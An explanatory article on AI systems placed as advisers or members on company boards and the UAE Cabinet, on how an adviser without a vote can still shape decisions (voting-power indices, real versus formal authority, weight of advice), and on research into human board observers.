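# How much influence an AI adviser gains when it holds no formal vote

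## Non-voting roles on boards, and the AI systems now given them

A non-voting AI adviser takes part in the work of a decision-making body, such as a company's board or a government's cabinet, but only the human members vote. It may process the papers, answer questions during the meeting and recommend a course of action. Companies have announced AI systems for their boardrooms since 2014, and the United Arab Emirates has extended the idea to its Cabinet. Withholding the vote is supposed to keep the decision with people. Whether it does depends on how far the papers, the options and the advice have already settled the matter before the vote.

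### What a director has that an observer lacks

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee it on their behalf. The board typically hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves strategy and budgets, and decides on transactions too large or delicate to leave to managers. In 2025, for example, the board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, dealt with 79 items at 21 meetings, according to *Board of Directors and its Committees*, a chapter of the fund's annual report. The items included the next year's budget, a bond issue, the purchase and sale of stakes in other companies, and performance targets for management. At 16 of the meetings, the members voted without gathering in person.

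Directors ordinarily have one vote each and decide by majority, as Samruk-Kazyna's do. Some companies give the chair a second, casting vote to break ties. The decision is collective, so a director who is outvoted still belongs to the board that made it.

The vote comes with a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty to the company. Care means, roughly, reading the papers, asking questions and reaching a view as a competent person would. Loyalty means putting the company's interest above one's own. At Samruk-Kazyna, for example, a director with a conflict of interest does not vote on the matter, and the minutes record this. A director who breaches these duties may have to compensate the company personally, although courts in many countries leave alone honest and informed business decisions that turn out badly.

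Bana and Julka (2026), in *The rise of AI board members*, a review for the International Bar Association, explain that most jurisdictions require directors to be natural persons (human beings). The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one human director. Directors also cannot pass on their duties, so they may take an AI system's advice but must answer for what they do with it.

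Several board roles come without a vote. One is the *non-voting observer*, who attends board meetings and receives the papers. Observers' rights come from a contract or the board's invitation, so they vary by company. Investors often ask for an observer's seat when their stake is too small to get them a directorship, or when they want to monitor their investment without taking on a director's liabilities. These observers can usually speak, normally agree to confidentiality, and may have to leave the room while the board takes legal advice or discusses the investor. Observers generally owe the company no fiduciary duty. Other organisations use the role for training. KiwiNet (2021), a network of New Zealand research organisations, created an observer role to develop "capability and diversity" in the leadership of its field.

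*Advisory director* has two meanings. In company practice, it often means an expert whom the board consults and who has no vote. In one research literature, it means a full director, with a vote and all the duties, who concentrates on advising managers and does less monitoring, such as checking the accounts or setting executive pay. Evidence that these voting directors improve a company's decisions is not evidence about advisers without a vote. A *director emeritus* is a former director who keeps an honorary title. The company may invite them to meetings and welcome their opinion, but the title carries no vote.

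### Four systems and what their owners report

The law has no settled category for an AI system in a non-voting board seat. Kole, in *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards*, places the few existing examples in a grey zone between a voting member and an ordinary analytical tool.

On 13 May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital fund that invested in therapies for age-related disease, announced that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. The press release, *Deep Knowledge Venture's Appoints Intelligent Investment Analysis Software VITAL as Board Member* (2014), describes a machine-learning tool that analysed financing trends in databases of life-science companies to predict successful investments.

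Accounts conflict on whether VITAL voted. Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* reported that the program would be the board's sixth member and vote on each investment like the others. ITBusiness.ca attributed the same claim to the fund's senior partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, and Bana and Julka also credit VITAL with voting rights. Kole writes that the fund introduced it as a non-voting member because Hong Kong company law did not allow more. Both versions could be true if the fund counted VITAL's output as a vote in its own procedure but the law did not recognise VITAL as a director.

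A rule the board adopted may have mattered more than VITAL's vote. Kole quotes the fund's managing director as saying that the board had agreed it "would not make positive investment decisions without corroboration by Vital". AICD's *Alan Finkel AO on robo-directors and artificial general intelligence* reports that Finkel, an Australian scientist, described the same rule to an audience of company directors. With one vote in six, VITAL would have lost to five people in favour of an investment. If the fund kept to the rule, a negative result from VITAL stopped the investment even against all five, whether or not the program had a formal vote. VITAL could only block investments, because a positive result did not commit the board to invest.

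The evidence that VITAL improved the fund's choices comes from the fund itself. In an interview reproduced in Appier's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*, Kaminskiy later said that the firm would have gone under without VITAL because it would have invested in "overhyped projects". His claim depends on a guess about what the board would have done without the program. Gizmodo's *Venture Capital Firm Appoints Machine Intelligence As Board Member* suggested from the start that the appointment was a bid for media attention.

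The International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi investment group and the largest listed company in the UAE, announced on 26 February 2024 that an AI system called Aiden Insight would attend its board meetings as a non-voting observer (IHC, 2024). Its tasks would include risk assessment, strategic planning, and monitoring ethics and compliance. The technology company G42 was then still developing the system with Microsoft. Middle East AI News' *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone* describes the 2024 version as an early pilot and dates the official launch to early 2025.

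By February 2025 the system had a different developer, Aleria, and a larger role. IHC (2025) described a dashboard that combined financial data from every subsidiary, a voice interface for directors' information requests, and software that generated reports and managed workflows. A human observer receives the same papers as everyone else, but Aiden, with or without a vote, supplies part of what the directors who use it see of the company.

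The chief executive, Syed Basar Shueb, said that IHC's senior executives had "adopted and implemented" Aiden's recommendations. The same promotional press release includes a quotation attributed to Aiden that describes it as "a C-level AI". A second version followed later in 2025, with a live news feed and a tool for looking up figures that the system had analysed in advance. Its recommendations after the first-quarter results included better tax planning, discipline in allocating capital, continued growth in priority sectors and vigilance about exposure to technology and energy markets. A consultant might have given the same advice to any large investment group. IHC's two announcements identify no decision that changed because of Aiden, so readers cannot tell whether it influenced the executives or recommended what they already intended to do.

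**The UAE's National Artificial Intelligence System.** In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the country's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that the system would become an advisory member of the Cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies from January 2026, as The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* reports. Its stated purposes were to support decision-making, analyse the councils' decisions immediately and give technical advice. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes the membership in the present tense. The two official statements establish the system's title and reach, but not who puts questions to it, whether ministers see its analysis before or after they have formed a view, or what happens when they disagree with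 it. The much larger scale sets this case apart, since a single system would advise bodies that otherwise deliberate separately.

In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest firms on the London stock market, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. The agent has no seat or title. According to Retail Banker International, executives and directors use it to review confidential material, prepare for meetings and check their decisions for bias, though for now it mainly helps executives prepare. Nicola Putland, the bank's corporate governance director, said Lloyds was "trialling AI tools" for faster analysis and a wider range of perspectives. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, also lists agenda planning as a use.

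Board Intelligence, a British company that sells software to boards, supplied the agent. Its chief executive, Pippa Begg, foresees a later stage in which such a system could interrupt a discussion to disagree or to warn directors of a trap, but she calls a formal vote for AI "a dangerous leap". She draws the conventional line, which allows a system to prepare the executives, help plan the agenda and interrupt the debate, and bars it only from voting.

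### Everyday use

Lloyds' trial is closer to what ordinary boards do with AI than any of the announced seats. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers around 30,000 board meetings a year in 25 countries, told Birchall that AI for now mostly summarises board papers and tidies minutes. But at one company that makes many acquisitions, a director asks an AI system to argue against every deal. McEnteggart has also heard of boards that used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job. This gives the system something close to a casting vote, even though it has no formal vote.

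Figures on how many directors do such things are poor. Board Intelligence surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs in 2026, and 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions should stay with people as AI improves. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, cites this alongside a July 2026 finding by the consultancy Deloitte that nearly half of public companies had not yet formally enabled or standardised the use of AI in board activities. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which has an interest in boards taking the subject seriously. More importantly, both figures cover only what boards have discussed or formally arranged, so they leave out directors who put the board papers through a chatbot the night before a meeting. A company with no formal arrangement may have several such directors.

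Bana and Julka cite a survey by SAP, another software seller, in which around 74% of executives said they had more confidence in business advice from AI than in advice from colleagues or friends. These self-reports are weak evidence of how executives decide on real proposals.

Outside observations of these systems are scarcer than announcements and surveys. Bana and Julka describe one study in which researchers brought AI into executive meetings at Giesswein, an Austrian company. The system helped less through its answers than by interrupting habitual thinking and slowing the discussion enough for people to reflect. This benefit depended on executives questioning its output. The study covers only one company, and its executive meetings rather than its board, but the findings come from direct observation.

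### SKAI, a system with a vote

Samruk-Kazyna gave its AI system a vote, which the other systems lack. SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) joined the fund's board on 26 September 2025, and a week later Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) presented it as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. Mark Freebairn, head of the board practice at the search firm Odgers, told Birchall of other boards that had given a bot a seat and a vote, but called this "very uncommon".

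In preparation, the fund loaded all its board documents since 2008 into SKAI. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, the Kazakh prime minister's official account of SKAI's first meeting, describes the system as able to produce reasoned recommendations and decisions on every agenda item. The account shows it doing a simpler task, reporting that the fund group's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in nine months, to 721 billion tenge, and forecasting that the year's total would comfortably exceed the plan. The fund's then chief executive said that SKAI "voted on all the items" at that meeting. The annual report records that SKAI took part in six of seven board meetings in 2025, and notes that members who missed meetings had "objective reasons". It gives no breakdown of votes, so it is unknown whether SKAI ever disagreed with the human directors.

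The fund's own documents describe SKAI differently. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, from a companion report, counts it among eight members. Samruk-Kazyna's *Information on Compliance/Non-Compliance with the Code of Corporate Governance* mentions only a system "based on artificial intelligence technologies" in use since September 2025. Kazakhstan's national railway, which the fund owns, filed a draft listing document in Hong Kong in 2026. Its chapter *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* lists SKAI as an additional board member "on a pilot basis". The country's financial regulator considers the appointment unlawful. The pilot has since lost its most visible supporter, the fund's chief executive. Smolina (2026), in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*, reports that the authorities detained the chief executive in November 2026 on suspicion of a corruption-related offence,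 and that a successor took over on 1 December with orders to reform the fund.

Even if SKAI's vote is valid and all eight members take part, under simple majority, and leaving aside any casting vote, it changes the result only when the other seven split four to three in favour of a proposal. Its analysis can reach all seven on every item, including those they pass unanimously. Aiden Insight's analysis can do the same at IHC without a vote. Having no vote would spare a human observer a director's fiduciary duty, but it makes no such difference between Aiden and SKAI, because no court can hold either program to that duty. IHC has withheld only a vote from a system that still supplies its directors with figures, forecasts and recommendations.

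## How to measure influence without a vote

An adviser influences a decision if the outcome differs from what it would have been without the adviser. Over many decisions, its influence is the share of outcomes that change because of it. To find out whether Aiden Insight influences IHC's board, someone would have to compare the board's decisions with those the same directors would have made without the system. Nobody can observe that second set of decisions. It is easier to count how often the board follows the system's recommendations, but that doesn't measure the same thing.

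This *agreement rate* can be high when the adviser has no influence at all. If a board approves 95% of the proposals it receives, a program that recommends approval every time will agree with the board 95% of the time, even if no director reads its output. A more capable system such as SKAI, which has years of board documents to draw on, may have learned to recommend what the directors would have approved anyway.

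The political theorist Brian Barry drew a similar distinction, as Lukes and Haglund recount in *Power and Luck* (2005). Barry defined luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying" and decisiveness as the increase in that probability when you try. If we treat an adviser's recommendation as what it wants, the agreement rate is luck plus decisiveness, and only the decisiveness is influence. Lukes and Haglund object that apparent luck may itself come from power, since powerful people can shape what others believe and which questions come up. The objection applies to an AI system that also prepares the board papers. If its summary has shaped the directors' views, a comparison that starts after they have read the summary will understate the system's influence.

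Voting records alone cannot distinguish influence from agreement. *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters* (Bovens and Beisbart, 2008) shows this with three judges who decide by majority. Two of them vote the same way 90% of the time, and the third votes independently. The votes on record look the same whether one of the pair follows the other or the two merely share political views. If one follows the other, switching the leader's vote from no to yes raises the chance of a majority yes from 5% to 95%, because the follower usually switches too. If they merely share views, switching one judge's vote leaves the other's unchanged, and the chance rises only from 5% to 55%.

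Bovens and Beisbart compare their measure to the average treatment effect in medicine, which is the average difference between patients' outcomes with a treatment and what those outcomes would have been without it. To find out who leads, they suggest checking who votes first, or changing one person's vote and seeing whether the other's changes. A company could run a similar experiment on an AI adviser by withholding its recommendation on randomly chosen items. With 79 items a year, as at Samruk-Kazyna, only a large effect would be distinguishable from chance.

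### Voting-power indices

Game theorists have several indices for the power that a vote confers. To calculate the Banzhaf index of one member, list every combination of yes and no votes that the other members could cast, and find the share of combinations in which this member's vote changes the result. In the notation of Koster, Kurz and colleagues (2013), in *The Prediction value*, the index of member i is

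β(i) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)]

where n is the number of members, S is any group of other members who vote yes, and v is 1 if the proposal passes and 0 if it fails. On Samruk-Kazyna's board, the seven people can vote in 2⁷ = 128 ways, and 35 of these are the four-to-three splits in favour that SKAI's vote can decide. SKAI's index is therefore 35/128, or about 0.27, if its vote is valid.

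Aiden Insight's index is zero by definition, whatever IHC's directors do with its advice, because it has no vote that could change a result. *On some properties of the Hoede-Bakker index* (Rusinowska and de Swart, 2007) lists properties that theorists expect of a power index, including that a member scores zero if and only if their vote can never make the difference between winning and losing.

The result also depends on which rule the analyst uses. Under Deep Knowledge Ventures' corroboration rule, VITAL could block an investment that a majority favoured. With five people deciding by majority, 16 of the 32 possible combinations of votes would produce a majority in favour, so VITAL's index would be one half. An analyst who read only the fund's legal constitution would have given VITAL an index of zero.

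Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004), in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, discuss an observer who has no vote but usually convinces the committee. They propose measuring a person's "effect": the chance that a proposal passes when the person supports it, minus the chance that it passes when the person opposes it. The persuasive observer has a large effect, but so does a powerless voter who reads the polls and always backs the likely winner. Häggström and colleagues accept that the measure does not distinguish between the two. Koster and colleagues use the same difference but call it, more cautiously, a "prediction value", because it measures how much an outsider learns about the outcome from knowing one person's position.

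In 1982 Hoede and Bakker took a different approach and started before the vote. As Rusinowska and de Swart explain, each member first has an inclination towards yes or no. Influence from other members may turn this into a different vote, and the votes then produce the group's decision. The Hoede-Bakker index of member k is

HB(k) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ gd(Bi)

Here i is a combination of inclinations in which k leans towards yes, B turns inclinations into votes, and gd is +1 if the group then decides yes and −1 if it decides no. The sum covers every such combination and treats each as equally likely. A score of 1 means the group always decides as k was inclined, and 0 means it does so half the time.

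Rusinowska and de Swart give the example of a family that approves a proposal only if both parents vote yes. The child's vote doesn't count, and the father always votes as the mother is inclined. The parents' votes count equally, so each has a Banzhaf index of one half. On the Hoede-Bakker index, the mother scores 1 and the father 0, which makes the mother a "hidden dictator".

The mother would still score 1 if she gave up her vote and left the decision to the father. An AI adviser that every director followed would also score 1, despite having a Banzhaf index of zero. But the hardest step on a real board is finding out who follows whom, which the analyst must know before calculating the score.

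### Formal and real authority

The Hoede-Bakker index takes it as given that some people follow others. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why someone with the right to decide would follow someone without it. They call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. In their model, a principal holds formal authority and an agent investigates on the principal's behalf. A board and its managers are one of their examples. The model runs as follows:

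1. Several projects are available, and at first they all look alike. Doing nothing is worth zero. At least one project is so bad that neither side would choose at random.
2. Both sides try to learn what the projects are worth. The agent succeeds with probability e and the principal with probability E. Either side can raise its chances by working harder, at an increasing cost.
3. If the agent succeeds, it recommends the project it prefers.
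4. If the principal has succeeded too, she chooses her own favourite and may overrule the agent. If she has learned nothing, she approves the recommendation, because on average the agent's favourite is worth something to her and a choice of her own could be disastrous.

Let B be the value to the principal of her own favourite project. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is at most 1 and is higher the better their interests align. Her expected payoff is

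E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − the cost of her effort

The first term covers the decisions she controls. The second covers those where she knows too little to judge and approves the agent's recommendation, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose a board understands 20% of proposals well enough to judge them, and its adviser understands 90%. The adviser then has real authority over 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of decisions, even though it has no formal authority. If the directors work until they understand 60% of proposals, the adviser's share falls to 36%.

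The principal works less when the agent is better informed (higher e) or better aligned with her (higher α), because she stops when the marginal cost of further effort reaches (1 − αe)B. A good adviser therefore gains real authority partly because directors can reasonably study less. Overload and urgency have a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who get involved only once the annual report arrives usually have to approve it.

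A principal who knows little can still get some benefit from formal authority. If the agent can prove what it says about a project, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent has produced evidence that rules out the harmful options. This requires evidence that she can check, which a bare recommendation doesn't provide.

The model needs some adjustment for an AI adviser. In the original, an agent investigates less under close supervision because it expects the principal to overrule it. Software does not lose motivation this way, so a board has less reason to limit its checks. AI can also make proposals easier for directors to understand, which raises E and reduces the adviser's real authority. But if that understanding comes from the same system as the recommendation, it does not give directors an independent basis for overruling the recommendation.

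### Measuring how far one person moves

For numerical judgements, psychologists measure an adviser's influence on a single person by the *weight of advice*. A participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, define the weight as

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

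Suppose a director first values a company at $100 million, the adviser values it at $200 million, and the director settles on $140 million. The weight is (140 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.4. A weight of 0 means the director ignored the advice, and 1 means the director adopted it completely. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions* notes that in this case nobody can tell whether the person followed the advice or stuck to their own answer.

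A weight of 0.4 is not equivalent to 40% of a vote, because its effect depends on the asking price. If the price is $120 million, a director who raises an estimate from $100 million to $140 million switches from no to yes. If the price is $150 million, the director votes no either way. Soll and Larrick pointed out, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, that a group's mean weight can conceal a mixture of strategies. Ten directors with a mean of 0.4 may all have moved 40% of the way to the advice, or four may have adopted it outright while six ignored it. With the same estimates and a price of $150 million, the first group would cast no votes in favour and the second would cast four.

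For yes-or-no decisions, researchers often use the *switch fraction*, which is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the person changed to its answer. The measure excludes cases of initial agreement because a person's agreement with an AI system does not show how its advice affected them, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. It also doesn't require a correct answer, which is useful for board decisions because their merits may stay in dispute for years. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) applied this logic to a budget that experts had recommended. The AI assistant argued that the budget was too high but never told participants how to decide, and the researchers counted a switch from approval to rejection as following its advice.

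The switch fraction cannbe calculated when people see the AI's analysis before forming a view, because they have no first answer to switch from. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead uses a control group that received no AI advice. If 40% of the control group disagree with the AI's recommendation, but only 30% of those who saw it do, the advice has changed the answers of a quarter of the people who would otherwise have disagreed. Governments have no such control group, and an outsider who does not know when UAE ministers see their system's analysis could not tell which measure to use.

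### Seven directors and one adviser

A simple model shows how often directors must defer to an adviser for it to have as much influence as a vote would give it. Seven directors decide by simple majority between two options, one of which is right. Each director is right 70% of the time and the adviser 80% of the time, all independently. A director defers by voting for the adviser's recommendation instead of following their own view, and the *following rate* is the share of decisions on which a director defers. Directors do not discuss the question, and whether they defer does not depend on whether the adviser is right. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real board.

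If the directors ignore the adviser, the board is right whenever at least four of them are. There are 35 ways to pick four directors out of seven, 21 ways to pick five, 7 ways to pick six and one way to pick all seven, so the probability is

35 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3³ + 21 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3² + 7 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3 + 0.7⁷ = 0.227 + 0.318 + 0.247 + 0.082 = 0.874

The board and the adviser agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the adviser has no influence, this happens with probability 0.8 × 0.874 + 0.2 × 0.126 = 0.724, or about 72% of the time.

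Now let the adviser replace one director and vote, while nobody defers to it. The outcome matches its vote if at least three of the six remaining directors vote the same way. When the adviser is right, each does so with probability 0.7, and the probability of at least three is

1 − (0.3⁶ + 6 × 0.7 × 0.3⁵ + 15 × 0.7² × 0.3⁴) = 0.9295

When the adviser is wrong, each director has a 0.3 probability of also being wrong and so voting with it. Swapping 0.7 and 0.3 in the formula gives 0.2557. The agreement rate is 0.8 × 0.9295 + 0.2 × 0.2557 = 0.7947, or about 79%.

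In the final case, the adviser has no vote, the seventh director is back, and each director independently defers to the adviser on half of decisions. A director votes with the adviser with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 when the adviser is right and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 when it is wrong. Replacing 0.7 and 0.3 in the first formula with 0.85 and 0.15 gives a 0.988 probability that at least four directors vote with a correct adviser. Using 0.65 and 0.35 gives 0.800 for a mistaken one. The agreement rate is 0.8 × 0.988 + 0.2 × 0.800 = 0.950, or about 95%.

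At a following rate near 14%, an adviser without a vote has the same agreement rate as it would with one. With seven directors, this means that about one director defers to the adviser per decision, on average.

| Adviser's position | Agreement rate | Outcomes changed by its involvement | Outcomes that would flip if it reversed its recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No vote, ignored | 72% | 0% | 0% |
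| Votes in place of one director, no deference | 79% | 7% | 19% |
| No vote, following rate 14% | 79% | 7% | 21% |
| No vote, following rate 50% | 95% | 23% | 79% |

The third column is the rise in the agreement rate above 72%. It measures influence exactly in this model because a seat or a deferred vote can move an outcome only towards the adviser's side. At a following rate of 50%, the adviser changes 23% of outcomes, since the board would have agreed with it on most of the others anyway. But 79% of outcomes would flip if its recommendation did, and that figure is the relevant one for a company worried about a faulty or manipulated system. The prediction value of Koster and colleagues would be about 0.45 even for the adviser that everyone ignores, if approval and rejection are each the right decision equally often.

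The 14% threshold depends heavily on the assumption that directors defer independently. If all seven defer on the same half of decisions, perhaps because those items are technical, the agreement rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.724 = 86%, not 95%. Each director would then have to defer on about 26% of decisions for the adviser to have as much influence as a vote would give it. Discussion could lower the threshold, since a director who defers and speaks early may persuade others. In the simulations in *Decision making dynamics in corporate boards*, a lobby of directors had more influence on the vote when its members spoke first.

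## What human observers and advisory directors achieve

In the model with seven directors, an adviser without a vote had as much influence as a voting member once directors deferred to it on about 14% of decisions. Research on human board observers has produced no comparable figure. Researchers have mostly counted how many investors use observers, asked practitioners what they expect of the role, and tracked share prices after an appointment. This evidence of influence is indirect, and its quality varies a lot.

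### Who appoints observers, and why

Observers are most common at startups funded by venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies and hope to sell them at a profit. In late 2023 two law professors, Nizan Geslevich Packin and Anat Alon-Beck, worked with the industry's trade association to survey the finance chiefs of 147 US funds. In *Board Observers*, they report that 82% of the funds used observers, including every fund that managed more than $500 million. Gasaway and Winter add in *The Board Observer* that 21% planned to use more.

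The survey counted a fund as a user if the fund had an observer at even one of its companies, so the results are weak evidence of how many boards have observers. The low threshold may also explain the result for large funds. Suppose a fund has a 10% chance of placing an observer at each company, independently. A fund with five companies would have a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance of having at least one observer, and a fund with 40 companies would have a 1 − 0.9⁴⁰ = 98.5% chance. The result could therefore reflect large funds' preference for observers or the number of companies they own. Packin and Alon-Beck (2026) also caution in *The Impact Observer* that their survey samples were small and self-selected.

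Every fund above $500 million named "information depth without fiduciary drag" as a main advantage, meaning that they get a director's information with less risk of a lawsuit. Gasaway and Winter, partners at the law firm Skadden, also point to bargaining. Founders have become more reluctant to give up board seats, and funding rounds have grown. The lead investor may get a directorship, while the others settle for an observer or for quarterly updates from management. US competition law restricts investors from placing directors on the boards of competing companies, which gives some of them another reason to ask for an observer.

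Lenders also use observers, especially at companies in financial trouble, where monthly or quarterly reports arrive too slowly. Hwang, Nili and McClane, whom Packin and Alon-Beck cite, found fifteen borrowers from 2011 to 2020 whose loan terms let lenders appoint a non-voting board member, and fourteen more in 2021 alone.

Many of these investors could not have had a vote, or could have had one only by taking on legal burdens. Their choice of an observer's seat shows that they prefer it to no seat, but they may still think it worse than a directorship.

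Observers are very rare at US public companies, which have to publish regular reports anyway. In France, however, about a quarter of large listed companies have one. In *Why large listed companies use board observers*, Löflund, Redor and colleagues (2025) went through hundreds of annual reports from 2010 to 2022 to find out why. Regulation is part of the reason. A French board may have at most 18 directors, no more than a third of them may be over 70, and at least 40% must be women. A director also stops counting as independent after 12 years. None of these limits apply to observers, so a company can keep a valued director who has become too old for the board by making them an observer.

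A company that does this gives up the person's vote but keeps their advice. This suggests that it expects the advice to matter, although some of these appointments may just be a courtesy to a long-serving colleague. Smaller and younger companies also used the role to attract busy executives who would have refused a directorship because of the time and legal risk. Löflund and colleagues describe the appeal as "same influence, far less downside", but they studied appointments and did not measure influence.

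About a quarter of the French observers later became directors. They were typically younger and less proven, and the observer's seat gave both sides a trial period. If observers already had a director's influence at less risk, it is a little surprising that so many accepted the promotion. They may have accepted for the pay and prestige, or because directors can vote.

### How observers work

*The Proper Role of the Board Observer*, a Kellblog guide for startups, explains how a person without a vote can change a meeting. The guide estimates that voting takes about a minute and discussion takes the other 99% of the time. Suppose an investor has one representative on a board of five directors and also sends an observer who talks as freely as the directors. The investor still has one vote in five (20%) but now has two of the six people in the discussion (33%).

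The guide calls this unfair to the other investors, who negotiated for their seats, and advises observers to do most of their work outside the meeting. Beforehand, an observer can read the slides and send the chief executive questions, which affects how the chief executive presents the material. During the meeting, the observer speaks when a director asks for their expertise. Afterwards, the observer takes a list of concerns to the chief executive in private. The author does this regularly and often finds it more effective than speaking at length in the meeting. A researcher who relied on minutes would miss much of the observer's influence, because minutes would not normally record the exchanges before and after the meeting.

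Some chief executives go further and seat observers along the wall, or let them attend only by video. Thomvest Ventures, a venture capital firm, quotes the investor Mark Suster's warning that without a rule of silence a five-person board "is really an 8-person 'board'". A writer for the firm ran an informal LinkedIn poll in which 62% of respondents thought an observer would add only marginal value to a startup's board, and about a quarter thought one was worth having. This is compatible with the wide use of observers, because the funds in the 2023 survey reported what they did to protect their own investments, while poll respondents judged what a board gains.

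Observers' influence varies greatly between companies. Jeremy Winter, a Skadden partner, says in OnBoard's *Board Observers* that some companies hope the observer will be "simply a fly on the wall", while in others observers are "some of the most respected voices in the room". Their influence can depend on who sent them. Kellblog recommends giving more leeway to observers from lenders, which may be able to bankrupt the company, and from corporate investors, which might buy it. Directors have reason to listen to these observers even when their advice is poor.

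### Microsoft at OpenAI

Microsoft, an investor of this kind, held the best-known observer's seat. It had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and supplied its computing power, but it had no seat on the board when the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Microsoft then obtained a seat as a non-voting observer.

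In May 2024, Packin and Alon-Beck, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Board Observers Improve Corporate Governance?*, presented Microsoft's observer seat on OpenAI's board as a prime example of how a company can learn about a partner's governance while complying with competition law. They also noted that the observer could tell Microsoft what the board discussed, and that Microsoft had since hired Mustafa Suleyman and his team from Inflection, an OpenAI competitor. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, after regulators began to scrutinise it.

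Microsoft's observer seat on OpenAI's board shows that an observer can get enough access to worry regulators, even without a vote. It is poor evidence of what an observer achieves, because Microsoft was also an investor and supplier and could put pressure on OpenAI without the seat. If the board had made a decision that suited Microsoft, nobody could have attributed it to the observer.

### What practitioners expect, and one claim that fails

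*The Impact Observer* proposes a new kind of observer, who would watch whether a company keeps its social and environmental commitments. In June 2025 Packin and Alon-Beck asked lawyers and investment professionals at a New York University conference about the idea, and eleven replied. Eight said their main concern was that such observers would have minimal impact and become symbolic. Two worried most about information leaks, and one about legal liability. Asked about benefits, six chose specialised expertise without extra liability, and four chose the trust of employees, customers and other stakeholders.

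These answers are expectations rather than reports of experience, because the role hardly exists yet. The article also summarises them too favourably. Its introduction says that only "a few" respondents feared the role would be cosmetic, although eight of the eleven named this as their main concern. Those eight may still have thought it unlikely, but the questionnaire had no question about likelihood. The introduction also says that most respondents believed an observer would detect problems sooner than the directors would, but none of the four questions in the published questionnaire covers this.

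A more serious problem is that the article cites nothing that supports its claim that venture-backed companies with observers "logged fewer cyber-event losses" and disclosed product-safety problems earlier. Its only source is the 2023 survey of finance chiefs, with a brief mention of a 23% difference in "risk-flagging". But another footnote in the article says that the survey collected no performance metrics, and gives cybersecurity detection rates as an example of what was missing.

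Packin and Alon-Beck are more persuasive on why observers might help. Observers don't face re-election and are less exposed to lawsuits, so they should find it easier to ask awkward questions. Their paper cites experiments by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in which disagreement encouraged group members to share information that the others lacked. But the dissenters in those experiments were ordinary group members with as much say as anyone else. Directors may find an observer easier to ignore than a fellow director, and the experiments do not show whether this would outweigh any greater freedom to disagree.

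### How share prices react

Two studies use share prices instead of opinions, and they reach opposite results. Both look at the *abnormal return*, which is the part of a share's movement that investors would not have expected without the news:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Researchers usually estimate the expected return from how the share normally moves with the market. If a company's shares rise by 3% around an announcement, and market movements alone would have raised them by 1%, the abnormal return is 2%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the daily abnormal returns around the event.

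In *How do investors react to the appointment of board observers?*, Blomkvist and Redor (2026) found that investors reacted positively when companies announced the appointment of observers. The reaction was more favourable when the observer brought resources, such as expertise and contacts, or helped to monitor management. Blomkvist and Redor conclude that the lack of a vote does not marginalise observers.

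To compare different kinds of observer, Blomkvist and Redor used entropy balancing, which reweights one group until its average characteristics match those of the other. This reduces the risk that an apparent difference between observers is really a difference in, say, company size. But the comparison is only between observers, so it does not show whether a company does better with an observer than it would have done without one.

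In *Are Boardroom Observers White Knights or Trojan Horses?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Choonsik Lee and Maniraj Muthyala describe their study of a narrower group, observers whom activist investors appoint at US companies. An activist buys a large stake in a company to change how it operates, and must describe its plans in a public filing. Investors usually welcome activists, but a company's share price fell when a filing announced that the activist could appoint an observer. It fell further if the activist had targeted the same company before.

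Activists might settle for observers mainly at companies they already expect to do badly. To deal with this, Lee and Muthyala used differences in legal risk between regions. Activists from regions with many shareholder lawsuits risk more by taking a directorship, so they choose observer seats more often, whatever the target company's condition. Observer appointments made for this reason also lowered share prices. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a plain comparison, but it depends on activists from those regions being otherwise similar to activists elsewhere. If they are also less experienced or less willing to fight, investors may have been reacting to that.

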